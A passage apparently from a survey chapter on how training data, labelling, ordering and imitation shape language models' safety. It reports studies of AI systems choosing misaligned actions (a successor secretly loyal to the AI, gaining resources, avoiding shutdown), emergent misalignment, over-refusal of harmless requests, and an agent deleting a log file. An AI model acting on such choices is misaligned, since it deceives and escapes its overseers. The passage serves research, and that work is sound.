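An early form was the *control tag*. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak and colleagues scored training text by how well it matched human preferences and trained models to predict the text given its score. The model learns what tends to follow a "good" or "bad" marker, and the developer supplies the good marker whenever the model is in use. In models of around 100 million weights, this gave less toxic output than fine-tuning after pretraining. Li, Chen and colleagues tried two similar schemes, in which they wrote each text's toxicity beside it in words or numbers. These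 did about as well on ToxiGen as strong steering of the clean model, but barely helped on the second set of prompts.

Later methods change more of the document. Suppose a web crawler collects a post that reads: "Old people never check who's calling. Say you're from the bank and get them to read you the code." Apart from deleting it, a developer could treat it in any of these ways:

| Treatment | What the model reads |
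|---|---|
| Control tag | A marker for bad text, then the post unchanged |
| Scattered warnings | The post, with a warning marker at random points in it |
| Rewriting | A radio discussion of how callers impersonate banks and what happens to people who lose their savings |
| Refusal | A conversation in which someone asks for help with such a call, and the reply declines, explains the harm and offers advice on protecting a relative |
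| Moral education | A short article on why it is wrong to exploit a frightened person's trust |
| Reflection | The post, then a verdict that the passage is unsafe, the type of harm and a signal to stop writing |

The control tag, the scattered warnings and the reflection all preserve the post, so the model is still trained to predict a fraudster's words. Rewriting keeps most of the information but removes the fraudster's voice. The refusal and the article keep little more than the fact that such frauds exist and the reasons against them.

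Classification errors affect these methods as well as filters. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared possible scorers, and one language model rated a student's article about robotic sunglasses 4 on a harm scale from 0 to 5, citing self-harm and radiation exposure. A filter that made this mistake would lose one article, but a labelling program would teach the model that sunglasses are dangerous.

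### Rewriting and refusal

Maini and colleagues combined most of these treatments in a model with 1.7 billion weights. They scored web text for harm from 0 to 5, taking the higher of two classifiers' scores to miss as little harmful text as possible. A language model then rewrote text with scores of 1 to 3 in twelve formats, including podcasts and classroom lectures, producing about 100 billion tokens. One original web page showed a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. In the rewrite, a child asks what is happening in the picture, and a parent explains lynching and racism.

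The team based refusal conversations on text with scores of 4 or 5, then turned those conversations into educational articles. The team also tried inserting warning markers at 5% of positions in unsafe text and nowhere in safe text. Because the model learns to predict the marker, a search program can use those predictions while the finished model writes. The program keeps several possible continuations, discards the half most likely to lead to a marker, and chooses the most likely continuation from the rest.

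All the models went through the same safety fine-tuning, and right after it they all refused nearly every harmful request. The differences appeared after the team fine-tuned them again on school mathematics problems, which contain nothing harmful but tend to wear away a model's refusals. The team then measured how often each model complied with harmful requests:

| Pretraining text | Compliance with harmful requests |
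|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a harm score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Safe text plus rewritten text | 33.6% |
| The same plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same plus moral education | 20.0% |
| The same plus warning markers | about 8% |

Average scores on general tests stayed between 42.7% and 43.5% for the combinations without markers. When the team used warning markers only in fine-tuning, compliance was about 30%, so including them in pretraining mattered.

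The model trained only on safe text did worse than the one trained on everything. Maini and colleagues explain that a model never exposed to unsafe patterns doesn't learn how to respond to them. This is probably the best-known evidence against filtering as a way to improve conduct, but the gap is only five points, some of which could be chance variation between training runs. The later gains are larger and harder to attribute to chance, but they have a fairly simple explanation, which is that pretraining on many polite refusals gives a model practice at what the test measures. The gain from the moral education articles is more interesting because they aren't conversations, but the team added them only after the refusals, so the results don't show what the articles would do alone.

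### Teaching a model to check its own text

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Safe Data* that even a perfectly safe corpus wouldn't be enough, because a model can work out harmful answers from harmless text. To demonstrate this, they built an artificial world of drugs and effects. The training text might state that drug A lowers blood pressure and drug B leads to heart failure. Naming a given drug's effect is always acceptable, even if the effect is bad, since patients need to know about side effects, but naming a drug that causes a given harmful effect counts as helping a poisoner.

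The team trained models with 135 million weights on different versions of this text and taught them to refuse the poisoner's questions. They then attacked the models in two ways. One attack wrote the beginning of an answer and let the model continue, and the other fine-tuned the model on harmless questions. These are the rates at which the models gave correct answers to the poisoner's questions, along with their accuracy on ordinary questions where the paper's text gives it:

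| Pretraining text | Forced opening | Harmless fine-tuning | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoner's answers deleted | 30.6% | 43.2% | – |
| Poisoner's answers rewritten as warnings | 43.0% | 62.0% | – |
| All harmful effects deleted | near 0% | near 0% | 53.9% |
| Poisoner's answers deleted, reflections added | 7.6% | 2.2% | 75.0% |

Deleting the poisoner's answers failed because the training data still included the fact that drug B leads to heart failure, and the model had learned from safe examples how to infer a cause from its effect. Rewriting did even worse, because a sentence warning that it would be dangerous to cause heart failure with drug B also reveals that drug B causes it. Deleting every mention of harmful effects worked, but it reduced accuracy on ordinary questions from 73.5% to 53.9%. Some of this drop was unavoidable because some of those questions were about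 side effects.

The *reflections* in the last row are short verdicts on the text just before them. The program divides a document into passages of, for example, up to 100 words, and after each one adds a note that the passage is safe, or that it is unsafe and in what way. An unsafe verdict also comes with a signal that ends the text. The scattered markers in *Safety Pretraining* may come before the harmful words they refer to, but reflections always come after the text they assess. The model therefore practises checking text as it learns to write it, and can use the skill later without a special search program. Post-training examples use the same format.

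Li, Tang and colleagues also tried this on ordinary web text with models of 1.7 billion weights. Given a harmful request and the first 20 characters of a compliant answer, a model trained without reflections gave an unsafe answer 64.2% of the time. Adding reflections in post-training alone cut this to 17.7%, and adding them in both stages cut it to 7.5%. Adding them in pretraining alone didn't help, and the rate was 65.5%. Most of the improvement therefore came from post-training, and reflections in pretraining helped only when post-training included them too.

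Reflections during pretraining made the model better at recognising harm. It caught 91.2% of unsafe responses, compared with 80.4% when reflections were added only in post-training, but it also raised slightly more false alarms. The advantage held for models from 135 million to 4 billion weights, though the gap in recognition narrowed as the models grew, perhaps because larger models can learn to recognise harm from fewer examples.

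The comparison also included the released model from *Safety Pretraining*. Fine-tuning it on harmful examples raised its rate of unsafe answers above 75%, or above 60% with the special search. It also scored 13% on a test of following instructions, about half the score of a conventionally trained model. Li, Tang and colleagues attribute this to the model refusing harmless requests. Maini and colleagues had not found this problem on their own test of harmless requests about sensitive topics, although they too mention a modest loss of helpfulness from excessive refusals.

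Reflections protect a model only while the developer controls it. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can mix a few of its own examples into each customer's data and make every answer begin with a reflection. With both measures in place, a model fine-tuned on harmful examples gave unsafe answers 7% of the time, compared with 79.5% without them. Without these measures, even harmless fine-tuning raised the rate from zero to about 21%. Like other safeguards that leave the knowledge in the weights, reflections were much less resistant to fine-tuning attacks than the biology filter in *Deep Ignorance*.

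### Reading about AI systems

The bad behaviour in these experiments was mostly human. Language models are also trained on a lot of text about AI systems, including fiction about machines that turn on their makers and research on how a real system might deceive its developers. If a model learns from such text how an AI tends to act, and a developer then tells it that it is an AI, it may act the same way. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) call this *self-fulfilling misalignment* in *Alignment Pretraining*, where misalignment means that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. The team includes Kyle O'Brien, who had earlier hoped to train models without text on AI safety.

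They trained four models with 6.9 billion weights each, using 500 billion tokens of web text and another 50 billion in a final stage with more high-quality material. They trained one model on the unchanged text. For another, they used a list of terms to remove most discussion of AI, which was about 9% of the text in the main stage and 8% in the final one. For the remaining two, they added artificial material, such as news articles, research papers, textbook chapters and science fiction, which made up about 1% of the total. One model's added material showed AI systems doing something misaligned, and the other's showed AI systems behaving well in the same situations.

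To test the models, the team generated 4,174 questions from blog posts, podcasts and textbooks about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make the new system loyal to the developers' goals, or make it loyal to the AI's own goals while it appears to follow the developers'. The misaligned action always has some practical appeal, such as gaining resources or avoiding a shutdown. The artificial documents covered 2,671 of the questions, with close to 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The other 1,503 questions, taken from textbooks, had no matching documents and tested whether the effect carried over to new situations.

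Every model had the same post-training, first on about two million example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action. For the two post-trained columns, the models were tested with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Pretraining text | Base, matched questions | Base, new questions | Post-trained, matched | Post-trained, new |
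|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 44.7% | 39.6% | 33.5% | 31.3% |
| AI discussion removed | 30.9% | 21.7% | 27.7% | 23.1% |
| Misaligned AI added | 50.8% | 40.1% | 20.9% | 14.5% |
| Aligned AI added | 9.2% | 5.9% | 9.3% | 7.1% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing discussion of AI, both before and after post-training. The benefit also extended to the new questions, while the effect of the extra misaligned examples didn't in the base models. The benefit remained after further fine-tuning on programming and multiple-choice questions. However, average ability fell by 2 to 4 percentage points.

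After post-training, the model that had read extra stories of misaligned AI made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on unchanged text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour made it easier for post-training to target, as happened with the forum text. That explanation is incomplete, because when they added the misaligned examples only near the end of pretraining, the post-trained models made misaligned choices about 42% of the time, more often than the model trained on unchanged text. The team has no clear explanation for the difference.

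The team asked each question with the options in both orders, so a model that always picks the first option scores 50%, the same as one that picks at random. The unchanged base model had the strongest preference for one position, so part of its 44.7% score in the table may reflect the position of the options rather than their content. OLMo 2, an open model of similar size that other developers had trained by more conventional means, scored 7.7% on the matched questions after its own post-training, so a low score doesn't require millions of documents about well-behaved AI.

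The extra documents also resembled the test questions, which Tice and colleagues acknowledge may be the main reason they worked. Adding general fiction with kind and steadfast AI characters instead helped far less. Choosing between two described actions is also much easier than behaving well through a long task. None of the pretraining mixtures prevented *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning on bad examples from one narrow area makes a model behave badly in general. After training on harmful medical advice, risky financial tips or reckless sports recommendations, all four models gave alarming answers on unrelated subjects.

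### Does good conduct require knowing about bad conduct?

Tice and colleagues point out that their good examples often describe an AI that considers a misaligned action and decides against it. The training data with AI discussion removed contained hardly any accounts of an AI facing such a choice. The researchers suggest that developers might combine methods by adding good examples, rewriting accounts of bad behaviour and filtering out particular technical details. One way to reconcile these results with the biology experiments is that filtering is good at removing specialised facts but doesn't by itself produce good conduct, which may require knowing what bad conduct is.

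The claim about facts has the best support, provided the deleted facts can't be inferred from the remaining ones, which was possible in the artificial world of drugs. That experiment also shows why labelling is unsuitable for dangerous facts, since a model trained on a warning about a poison still learns which substance is poisonous.

There is decent evidence that filtering doesn't produce good conduct by itself. The model trained only on safe web text complied with harmful requests slightly more often than the one trained on everything, and removing discussion of AI left a model that still made misaligned choices more than a quarter of the time after post-training. But removing that discussion did cut the base model's misaligned choices from 44.7% to 30.9%. If a model had to be trained on text about bad conduct to avoid it, the removal should have made things worse. Filtering also helped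 a little when the team combined it with the good examples. The base model's rate fell from 9.2% to 4.2%, and the gap after post-training was only two points.

The idea that good conduct requires knowledge of bad conduct is therefore the least certain part. The forum experiment supports it for offensive language, but only when someone corrects the model afterwards. The reflection experiment shows that practice at recognising harm doesn't change a model's behaviour until post-training connects that recognition to behaviour. Rathi and Radford's medical filter also counts against the idea, since it made refusals of health questions more reliable, though only for the subject as a whole.

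"Knowing what bad conduct is" could also mean either having read a description of it or having seen it directly. A person can understand fraud from a newspaper report without ever reading a fraudster's script. The forum posts were like the script, and rewritten text is like the report. Tice and colleagues' good examples are also closer to the report, because they explain why the AI turned the misaligned action down. If reports are enough, a developer could delete every script without making the model behave worse. The same question comes up in post-training with inoculation prompting, in which developers tell a model during training that they are asking for a bad behaviour.

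None of these experiments separates the two kinds of knowledge. A decisive experiment would make six versions of the same body of text. One would keep the bad conduct as it is, one would delete it, one would label it, and one would rewrite it. The other two would delete it and add examples of good conduct, which would describe the rejected alternative in one version and never mention it in the other. Each version would come with and without a set of specialised facts, to test whether removing facts affects conduct. All the models would train on the same number of tokens and go through the same post-training. The test would use kinds of misconduct that appear in neither the added examples nor the post-training data, and would score whether a model recognises misconduct separately from how it acts.

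Tice and colleagues put the cost of one of their 6.9-billion-weight models at about $35,000. Training twelve versions three times each would cost roughly $1.3 million, which is a lot for a university group but very little for a large AI company. The main comparison would be between the two sets of good examples. If models that never read about the rejected alternative did just as well in unfamiliar situations, developers could filter out bad conduct and teach only the good. If they did well only in familiar situations, developers would have a strong reason to keep at least a description of what the models should avoid.

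## The order in which material and tasks are presented

After choosing which documents to train a model on, a developer has to decide their order. Most developers shuffle them randomly. A *curriculum* is instead a planned order, usually from easy material to hard.

### Difficulty, order and pace

Inamdar, Anderson and colleagues (2026) explain in *Level Up* that designing a curriculum means choosing a measure of each example's difficulty, an order based on that measure, and a pace, which is how much training each level of difficulty gets. Someone teaching a model arithmetic might measure difficulty by the number of steps in the solution, put the problems with the shortest solutions first, and train on 1,000 problems at each level. A curriculum can also go from hard to easy, starting with the longest solutions.

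The developer gives each example x a difficulty d(x) and sets a limit c(t) that rises during training. At time t, the model trains only on examples with d(x) ≤ c(t). While the limit is low, the curriculum filters out the harder examples. But the limit eventually reaches every example, so a curriculum can't keep a dangerous fact out of the finished model. It can only change what the model has learned before it trains on that fact and what it trains on afterwards.

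Some curricula keep easy examples in the mixture as the difficulty limit rises. Others sort the examples from easiest to hardest, so the model sees only hard ones by the end of training. This second approach is riskier than it looks, because a model can lose skills it is no longer trained on. Developers can also stage an agent's actions, for example by giving it access to real systems a little at a time.

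### From "starting small" to curriculum learning

*Learning and development in neural networks* (Elman, 1993) provided much of the support for the idea that early limits help a learner. Elman trained small networks on sentences with relative clauses, such as "The dogs that the cat sees run", where a network has to connect "run" with "dogs", several words back. The networks failed to learn the task when they had a full-sized memory from the start, but succeeded when their memory began very short and gradually grew. A network with a short memory can't use connections between distant words, so at first it learns only from short stretches of text.

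*Incremental Learning, or The Importance of Starting Small*, an earlier conference version of the work, reported that presenting the material in stages also helped, so restricting the learner and restricting its input had a similar effect. Elman suggested that the long development of human children might likewise help them learn.

Later simulations contradicted this result. In the conference paper *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, Rohde and Plaut reported that networks of this type could learn language-like sequences without simplified input at the start. In a longer paper, *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence* (1999), they again didn't find the benefit that Elman had found. If starting small helps in some simulations but not in similar ones, the benefit probably depends on details of the training.

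Yoshua Bengio and three colleagues gave the method its present name in *Curriculum Learning* (2009), where they argued for moving from simpler to harder examples. Results since then have been mixed. According to Inamdar and colleagues, curricula have helped mainly when data is scarce or noisy, in reinforcement learning, and in post-training on reasoning problems. With large amounts of clean data, or with networks that have many more weights than the task needs, they have often made no difference to the final result. Even in BabyLM, a challenge to pretrain language models in ways inspired by child development, various curricula failed to beat ordinary training.

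### Sorting a pretraining corpus

A language model usually reads each pretraining document only once, so the order determines how much the model has already learned when it reaches each document. Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, tested several orders on a fixed set of passages from The Pile, a public collection. One order was random. The others sorted the passages by the age at which people usually learn the words in them, by how common the words are, or by how varied the verbs are. The models had between 14 million and 410 million weights and trained on 300 billion tokens. The researchers also trained models with a billion weights, but only on the random and verb-variety orders.

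To see whether presentation order changed the course of learning, researchers recorded 14 statistics about the models' weights at intervals and used them to divide training into phases. Under every order, the models went through the same phases but spent different amounts of time in each.

The clearest differences were in how stable training was. Each small batch of text suggests an adjustment to the weights, and different batches suggest different adjustments. The *gradient noise scale* measures how much they disagree:

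noise scale = (total variance of the suggested adjustments) ÷ (squared length of the average adjustment).

In models of 14 to 70 million weights, random order tended to produce a higher noise scale than the sorted orders. Small models trained in random order also became worse at prediction late in training, around the time the network's last layer seemed to reach its capacity. The sorted orders largely avoided this. With shorter training of 10 to 60 billion tokens, the orders looked much the same. At 410 million weights, the gap had mostly disappeared, and Elgaar and Amiri don't treat their billion-weight runs as evidence that curricula have a lasting advantage in large models.

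Effects varied across particular abilities. Sorting by verb variety raised accuracy on one type of "what" or "who" question by about nine percentage points on average, but gave no benefit at 410 million weights. Sorting by word frequency lowered accuracy on phrases such as "at most three" by about 14 points. When the team reversed the verb-variety order for a small model, the accuracy advantage late in training disappeared.

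It is hard to say how much of this was due to difficulty. Sorting by word frequency moved programming sites to the beginning, medical abstracts towards the middle and much of the general web text to the end, so the models were also trained on subjects in a different order. The text ranked as easiest included a lot of computer code and specialised vocabulary, which few teachers would consider suitable for beginners.

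The ZGCM Team (2026) had the same problem while building *ZGCM-1*, an open model with about 7.4 billion weights. Their score for vocabulary complexity ranked a program that constructs maps among the easiest code and a two-line command for loading a file among the hardest. It also ranked a one-line statement that (a + b) + c = a + (b + c) as harder than almost all the other mathematics. They therefore sorted only ordinary prose and mixed in shuffled code and mathematics at a steady rate.

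The team compared this curriculum with random order by training two models on 10 billion tokens each. The scores below are the prediction penalty in bits per byte of text, so lower is better.

| Test material | Random order | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 1.99 | 0.81 |
| Mathematics | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Exam questions in many subjects | 1.03 | 1.12 |
| School science | 1.05 | 1.09 |
| Everyday situations | 1.05 | 1.08 |

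Random order did better on all three general tests. The team offers the apparently enormous improvement in programming only as a sign of direction, because it didn't match the test samples for that comparison. The two subjects that improved were the two that the curriculum left unsorted, so the gains can't have come from reading easy programs before hard ones. The team used the curriculum for the first 0.99 trillion tokens of pretraining and then trained on another 3.2 trillion without it. Since the controlled comparison covers only 10 billion tokens, it can't show whether any benefit lasted.

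For a large model with plenty of text, shuffling seems about as good as sorting by these measures. That is mildly encouraging for a developer who wants to postpone some material for safety reasons, because an unusual order probably wouldn't reduce the model's general ability much.

### How practice at one level affects another

Curricula have a better record in post-training, though the best order still varies by task. Ding and Ye (2026) try to explain why in *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics*. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-weight model on Sudoku puzzles, artificial mathematics problems and programming tasks, measuring difficulty by the number of blank cells, the number of reasoning steps and how often a GPT model succeeded. The mixed schedule in this table went from easy to hard but replaced half the examples at each stage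 with random ones.

| Task | Easy to hard | Mixed | Random | Test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 20.5% | 19.0% | 16.4% | 1,000 |
| Mathematics | 35.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% | 200 |
| Programming | 58.0% | 58.2% | 60.7% | 200 |

A different schedule performed best each time. The margin in programming was about five problems, so that result could easily be luck, but the Sudoku result is more reliable.

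Their explanation uses the *gradient*, a list of numbers that gives the direction in which changing the weights would raise the penalty fastest. Training moves the weights a small step the other way. Let gⱼ be the gradient for problems at level j, and η the size of the step. After one step of practice on level j, the penalty on level i changes by approximately

change in penalty at level i ≈ −η (gᵢ · gⱼ).

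If the two gradients point in broadly similar directions, their product is positive and practice at one level also helps the other. If the product is negative, practice at level j makes the model worse at level i. To compare levels fairly, Ding and Ye divide by the benefit of practising level i directly:

relative transfer from j to i = (gᵢ · gⱼ) ÷ (gᵢ · gᵢ).

Suppose a model has two weights, with a gradient of (2, 0) on easy problems and (1, 3) on hard ones. The dot product of the two gradients is 2, and the dot product of the easy gradient with itself is 4, so the transfer from hard to easy is 2 ÷ 4, or 0.5. A step of practice on hard problems therefore helps with easy ones half as much as a step on easy problems would. The dot product of the hard gradient with itself is 10, so the transfer from easy to hard is 2 ÷ 10, or 0.2. If the hard gradient were (−1, 3) instead, the transfer from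 hard to easy would be −0.5, and practising hard problems would make the model worse at easy ones.

Ding and Ye measured transfer in the last stage of the curriculum and found that practice on the hardest Sudoku puzzles still helped a lot with the easier ones. This makes some sense, since a puzzle with many blanks becomes an easy one once most of them are filled in. Transfer was much weaker in mathematics and programming. A strict curriculum ends with only hard problems, so in those subjects little in the last stage helped the model maintain its performance on the easier ones.

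The researchers then built a schedule that estimates transfer every 25 steps, using eight examples from each level, and gives extra practice to the levels that benefit least from the current one. It scored 23.1% on Sudoku, 42.8% on mathematics and 61.9% on programming, ahead of all three fixed schedules. The lead in programming was again only a couple of problems. But the adaptive schedule also improved larger models, raising a 7-billion-weight model's score on the mathematics problems from 76.6% to 81.9%.

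Training from hard to easy sometimes works better than training from easy to hard. In *What Makes a Good Curriculum?*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models on the same 20,000 mathematics problems in different orders. When they sorted the problems by number of reasoning steps, the Llama model with 8 billion weights scored 70.9% on a test of school mathematics after training from hard to easy, 60.4% from easy to hard and 62.5% in random order. On a harder test, easy to hard did slightly better. Another model, Mistral, scored lower on that harder test with either sorted order than with random order. Each test had 512 problems, so differences of one or two points mean little, but a ten-point difference is hard to dismiss as chance.

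One reason for the disagreement may be that these measures of difficulty don't take the learner into account. A problem with eight steps might be routine for one model and hopeless for another. Inamdar and colleagues instead rank a series of models from weak to strong and look for *transitional problems*, which every model above a certain level solves and every model below it fails. In their experiments on school mathematics, training a small model on these problems from easier to harder worked better than random order, and the reverse order worked worse than random. Part of the benefit may come from the choice of problems rather than their order. In one experiment, where the stronger "models" were the same model with more worked examples in its prompt, going from easy to hard had a smaller advantage, and the researchers remark that transitional problems seem to be good training material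 in general.

### Choosing tasks for pass-or-fail rewards

Choosing the right level matters even more in reinforcement learning, because a task that is much too hard or much too easy may teach the model nothing. Take a programming task with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. In one common method, the model attempts the same task several times, and training compares the attempts with each other. Each attempt gets a score called its *advantage*:

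advantage = reward for this attempt − average reward for the group.

If two attempts out of eight pass, the average reward is 0.25. Each successful attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each failed attempt has an advantage of −0.25, so training makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. If all eight fail or all eight pass, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is 0. The size of the adjustment to the weights is proportional to the advantage, so the comparison doesn't change the weights, even though the developer has spent compute on eight attempts.

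How often this happens depends on the model's chance of success. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all G attempts in a group succeed with probability p^G, and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^G. The group is useful in the remaining cases:

probability of a mixed group = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

| Chance of success per attempt | Mixed groups with 8 attempts | Mixed groups with 64 attempts |
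|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6.2% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 47.4% |
| 10% | 57.0% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 99.2% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 57.0% | 99.9% |
| 99% | 7.7% | 47.4% |

With groups of eight attempts, a task that the model passes half the time is about 13 times as likely to produce a useful comparison as one it passes 1% of the time. A developer can therefore save a lot of computing by choosing tasks of medium difficulty and replacing them as the model improves. With two attempts, the chance of a useful comparison is 2p(1 − p), where p is the model's success rate. This is twice the measure that Jia and colleagues use for how much a model's success varies from attempt to attempt. They found some signs that prioritizing problems with uncertain outcomes also helps in ordinary fine-tuning, which doesn't compare attempts.

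Larger groups make hard tasks more useful. If the model completes a task in 1% of attempts, going from eight attempts per group to 64 takes eight times as much computation but raises the share of mixed groups only about sixfold, from 7.7% to 47.4%. The developer can also make the task easier at first. Suppose a task has ten steps and the model gets each one right 63% of the time, so that it completes all ten in about 1% of attempts. If the developer supplies the first five steps, the model completes the rest in about 10% of attempts, and the share of mixed groups, with eight attempts each, rises from about 8% to 57%. The developer can then supply fewer steps as the model gets better.

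Selecting tasks in this way is risky because the developer has to estimate the model's pass rate, p, from a limited number of attempts. A task that the model passes 10% of the time will still produce eight failures in a row 43% of the time, so a program that discards tasks after eight failures would throw away many that the model was ready to learn from.

The table is symmetrical, so rare failures are as hard to learn from as rare successes. Suppose an agent should never delete a certain log file, and it does so in 1% of attempts. About 92% of groups of eight will contain no deletion, and training on those groups does nothing to discourage it. Reward of this kind can probably reduce a common bad habit quickly, but progress will slow as the habit becomes rare. If a selection program also drops every task the model seems to have mastered, nobody will notice when later training makes the model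 worse at one of them. Keeping a few mastered tasks in the mixture would reveal the loss, and a failed attempt on one of them would again provide a training signal.

### When to introduce safety material

Developers can schedule training material by characteristics other than difficulty. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied when a model starts to read material designed to make it safer. They used the same rewritten text, refusal conversations and warning markers as *Safety Pretraining*.

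They pretrained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens. Each model at first read only text that had been rated safe, and they added the safety material at a chosen point. A start time of 0% meant that the model read safety material from the beginning, and 100% meant that it never read any.

| Start time | Tokens before safety material | Tokens with it in the mixture | Average on general tests |
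|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 600 billion | 37.2% |
| 20% | 120 billion | 480 billion | 36.7% |
| 60% | 360 billion | 240 billion | 35.6% |
| 100% | 600 billion | 0 | 36.1% |

Starting early did not reduce general ability. The 0% model's small advantage comes mostly from a trivia test, on which it scored 12.7%, compared with 6.0% for the model that read only safe text. This difference may be partly because rewritten text keeps facts that a filter would have removed.

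At several stages, the team measured how often each model complied with harmful requests. They tested both ordinary generation, in which the model picks each token at random from the ten most likely, and the search based on the warning markers. The safest start time depended on which method they used.

| Stage or test | Safest start, ordinary generation | Safest start, marker search |
|---|---|---|
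| Straight after pretraining | 20% to 60% | 0% |
| After post-training | 20% to 60% | 0% |
| After further fine-tuning on school mathematics | About 20% | 0% |
| Automated search for attack strings | Little difference | 20% to 60% |

An early start plausibly helps the marker search because the search relies on the model's estimate of when a marker is likely, and a model that sees markers throughout pretraining has more practice at making that estimate. Simple classifiers could also separate safe from unsafe text more cleanly in the activations of models with earlier starts, especially when the training text included markers. The attack results don't fit this explanation, since a delayed start gave the marker search much better protection there, which Sam and colleagues call surprising.

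For ordinary generation, they suggest that a model may need some general knowledge of language and the world before safety material can help much. A model that reads refusals too early might learn a shallow rule, such as refusing when certain words appear. The experiment didn't test this hypothesis directly. Starting early didn't make the models noticeably more likely to refuse harmless requests in ordinary generation, and those that started at 0% or 20% were slightly more willing to answer them.

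The researchers acknowledge that a model with a later start also reads less safety material, so the comparison mixes the effect of timing with the effect of quantity. They reply that more safety material didn't consistently produce a safer model. This rules out the simplest form of the objection, that more material always makes a model safer, but a model might still benefit from more material up to some point and then suffer from too much. A better test would give every model the same number of safety documents and change only when they appear. The spread the researchers report for ordinary generation also seems to come from sampling each model's answers five times, so it wouldn't show how much two models trained on the same schedule might differ.

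In this experiment, a filter kept harmful text out of the training data during the delay. Harmful text, with its warning markers, was then introduced at the same time as the rewritten text and the refusals. None of the schedules exposed a model to unlabelled harmful text for the first 20% of training and then tried to correct the result, so the delayed start does not support training a model on the raw web first and teaching it to behave later.

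### Early protection and later training

Introducing safety material early guards against bad habits forming before the developer acts to prevent them. Minder and colleagues claim that early exposure can have lasting effects, which is a reason to take this risk seriously. However, later training may gradually overwrite what the model learned about safety. The experiment by Sam and colleagues offers only limited evidence on this, because safety material stayed in the mixture until the end of pretraining once it was introduced, so no model learned about safety early and then trained on hundreds of billions of tokens of other material.

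The best evidence comes from the fine-tuning on school mathematics, which contained nothing about safety. After this fine-tuning, the marker search worked best when safety material had been included from the start of pretraining. Ordinary generation was safest when the material had been introduced about 20% of the way through, though including it from the start also worked well. Both results favour introducing safety material early rather than waiting until pretraining is more than half finished. They also show that the protection can survive some unrelated training, though one pass through a set of school problems is a fairly mild test.

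The formula that Ding and Ye use for difficulty levels can also be applied here if level i stands for refusing harmful requests and level j for mathematics. A step of mathematics training weakens the refusals when the two gradients conflict. The formula has no term for when the model learned to refuse, so early safety training can help only by leaving the weights in a state where later material conflicts less with refusing, or where refusals must weaken more before the model starts to comply. Early training may well have either effect, but it doesn't guarantee them.

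Material introduced late in training can have a strong influence, as it did when Tice and colleagues added misaligned examples only near the end of pretraining. A developer who stopped using safety material halfway through would take a considerable risk with the material that followed.

A developer can include safety material throughout training, just as the mixed schedule that did best on mathematics problems kept random examples from other levels in every stage. For conduct, the evidence so far favours starting this material near the beginning of pretraining, perhaps after a short period of safe text, and continuing it through every later stage. For dangerous facts, the schedule makes little difference, because a model can learn a recipe as well in the last week of training as in the first. Once a developer has published a model's weights, other people can train it further and so control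 what it learns last.

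## Learning from one's own mistakes

Filtering, labelling and ordering apply to material that someone else produced. Once a system acts for itself, its own errors also affect which situations it encounters, and training on an expert's correct behaviour may prepare it poorly for those situations.

*Imitation learning* trains a system to copy an expert. In its simplest form, *behaviour cloning*, each training example pairs a situation the expert faced with the action they took. Pretraining a language model has the same form, with human writers as the experts and the next token as the action.

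Suppose a skilled driver records many laps of a racetrack, always staying close to the middle. A system trained on these laps takes one bend slightly too wide and ends up near the edge. The driver never went near the edge, so the recordings don't include the sharp turn needed to get back. The system's next action is therefore more likely to be wrong than its last, and another mistake takes it even further from anything in the recordings.

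### Why errors compound

Suppose a task has T steps, each with a cost from 0 for a perfect step to 1 for a complete failure. In the situations the expert reached, the learner chooses a different action from the expert at an average rate of ε per step. For simplicity, assume the expert always takes the same action in the same situation.

Until the learner first departs from the expert's behaviour, it meets the same situations as the expert, so the rate ε applies. The chance of at least one departure in T steps can't be more than the sum of the chances at each step, which is Tε. A learner that never departs does exactly as well as the expert. One that does may be lost for the rest of the task, at a cost of up to 1 per step, or T in total. On average, then,

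extra cost ≤ Tε × T = T²ε.

For a task of T = 100 steps and an error rate of ε = 0.001 per step, the learner departs from the expert in at most 10% of runs, and the bound is 10, a tenth of the maximum cost. Doubling the length of the task raises the bound to 40. If errors are equally likely at every step, the bound for 100 steps falls to about 5, because a late error leaves fewer steps for further errors.

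Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, credit this bound to earlier work by Ross and Bagnell and note that growth this fast does occur in some problems. They cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. If the program always receives the correct previous item and errs once in 1,000 predictions, it makes 0.1 mistakes on average in a sequence of 100. If it uses its own previous prediction, Kääriäinen's formula gives about 4.7 mistakes, because one wrong item tends to make the following ones wrong.

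### Letting the learner make the errors

Ross and colleagues proposed a solution called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The expert first performs the task, and the developer trains a policy on the recordings. That policy then performs the task itself, while the expert states the right action for every situation it reaches. The developer adds these answers to the earlier examples, trains a new policy on the whole collection, and repeats the process. At the end, the developer keeps the policy that does best on a separate test.

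To see why this helps, imagine that the learner controls the first few steps of a task and the expert takes over for the rest. Giving the learner one more step changes the outcome only if it chooses a different action from the expert at that step. Let u be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost when the expert handles everything afterwards. If the learner errs at an average rate of ε in the situations that it reaches itself, one extra step of control adds at most u times the chance of an error at that step. Going from full expert control to full learner control takes T such changes, so

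extra cost ≤ uTε.

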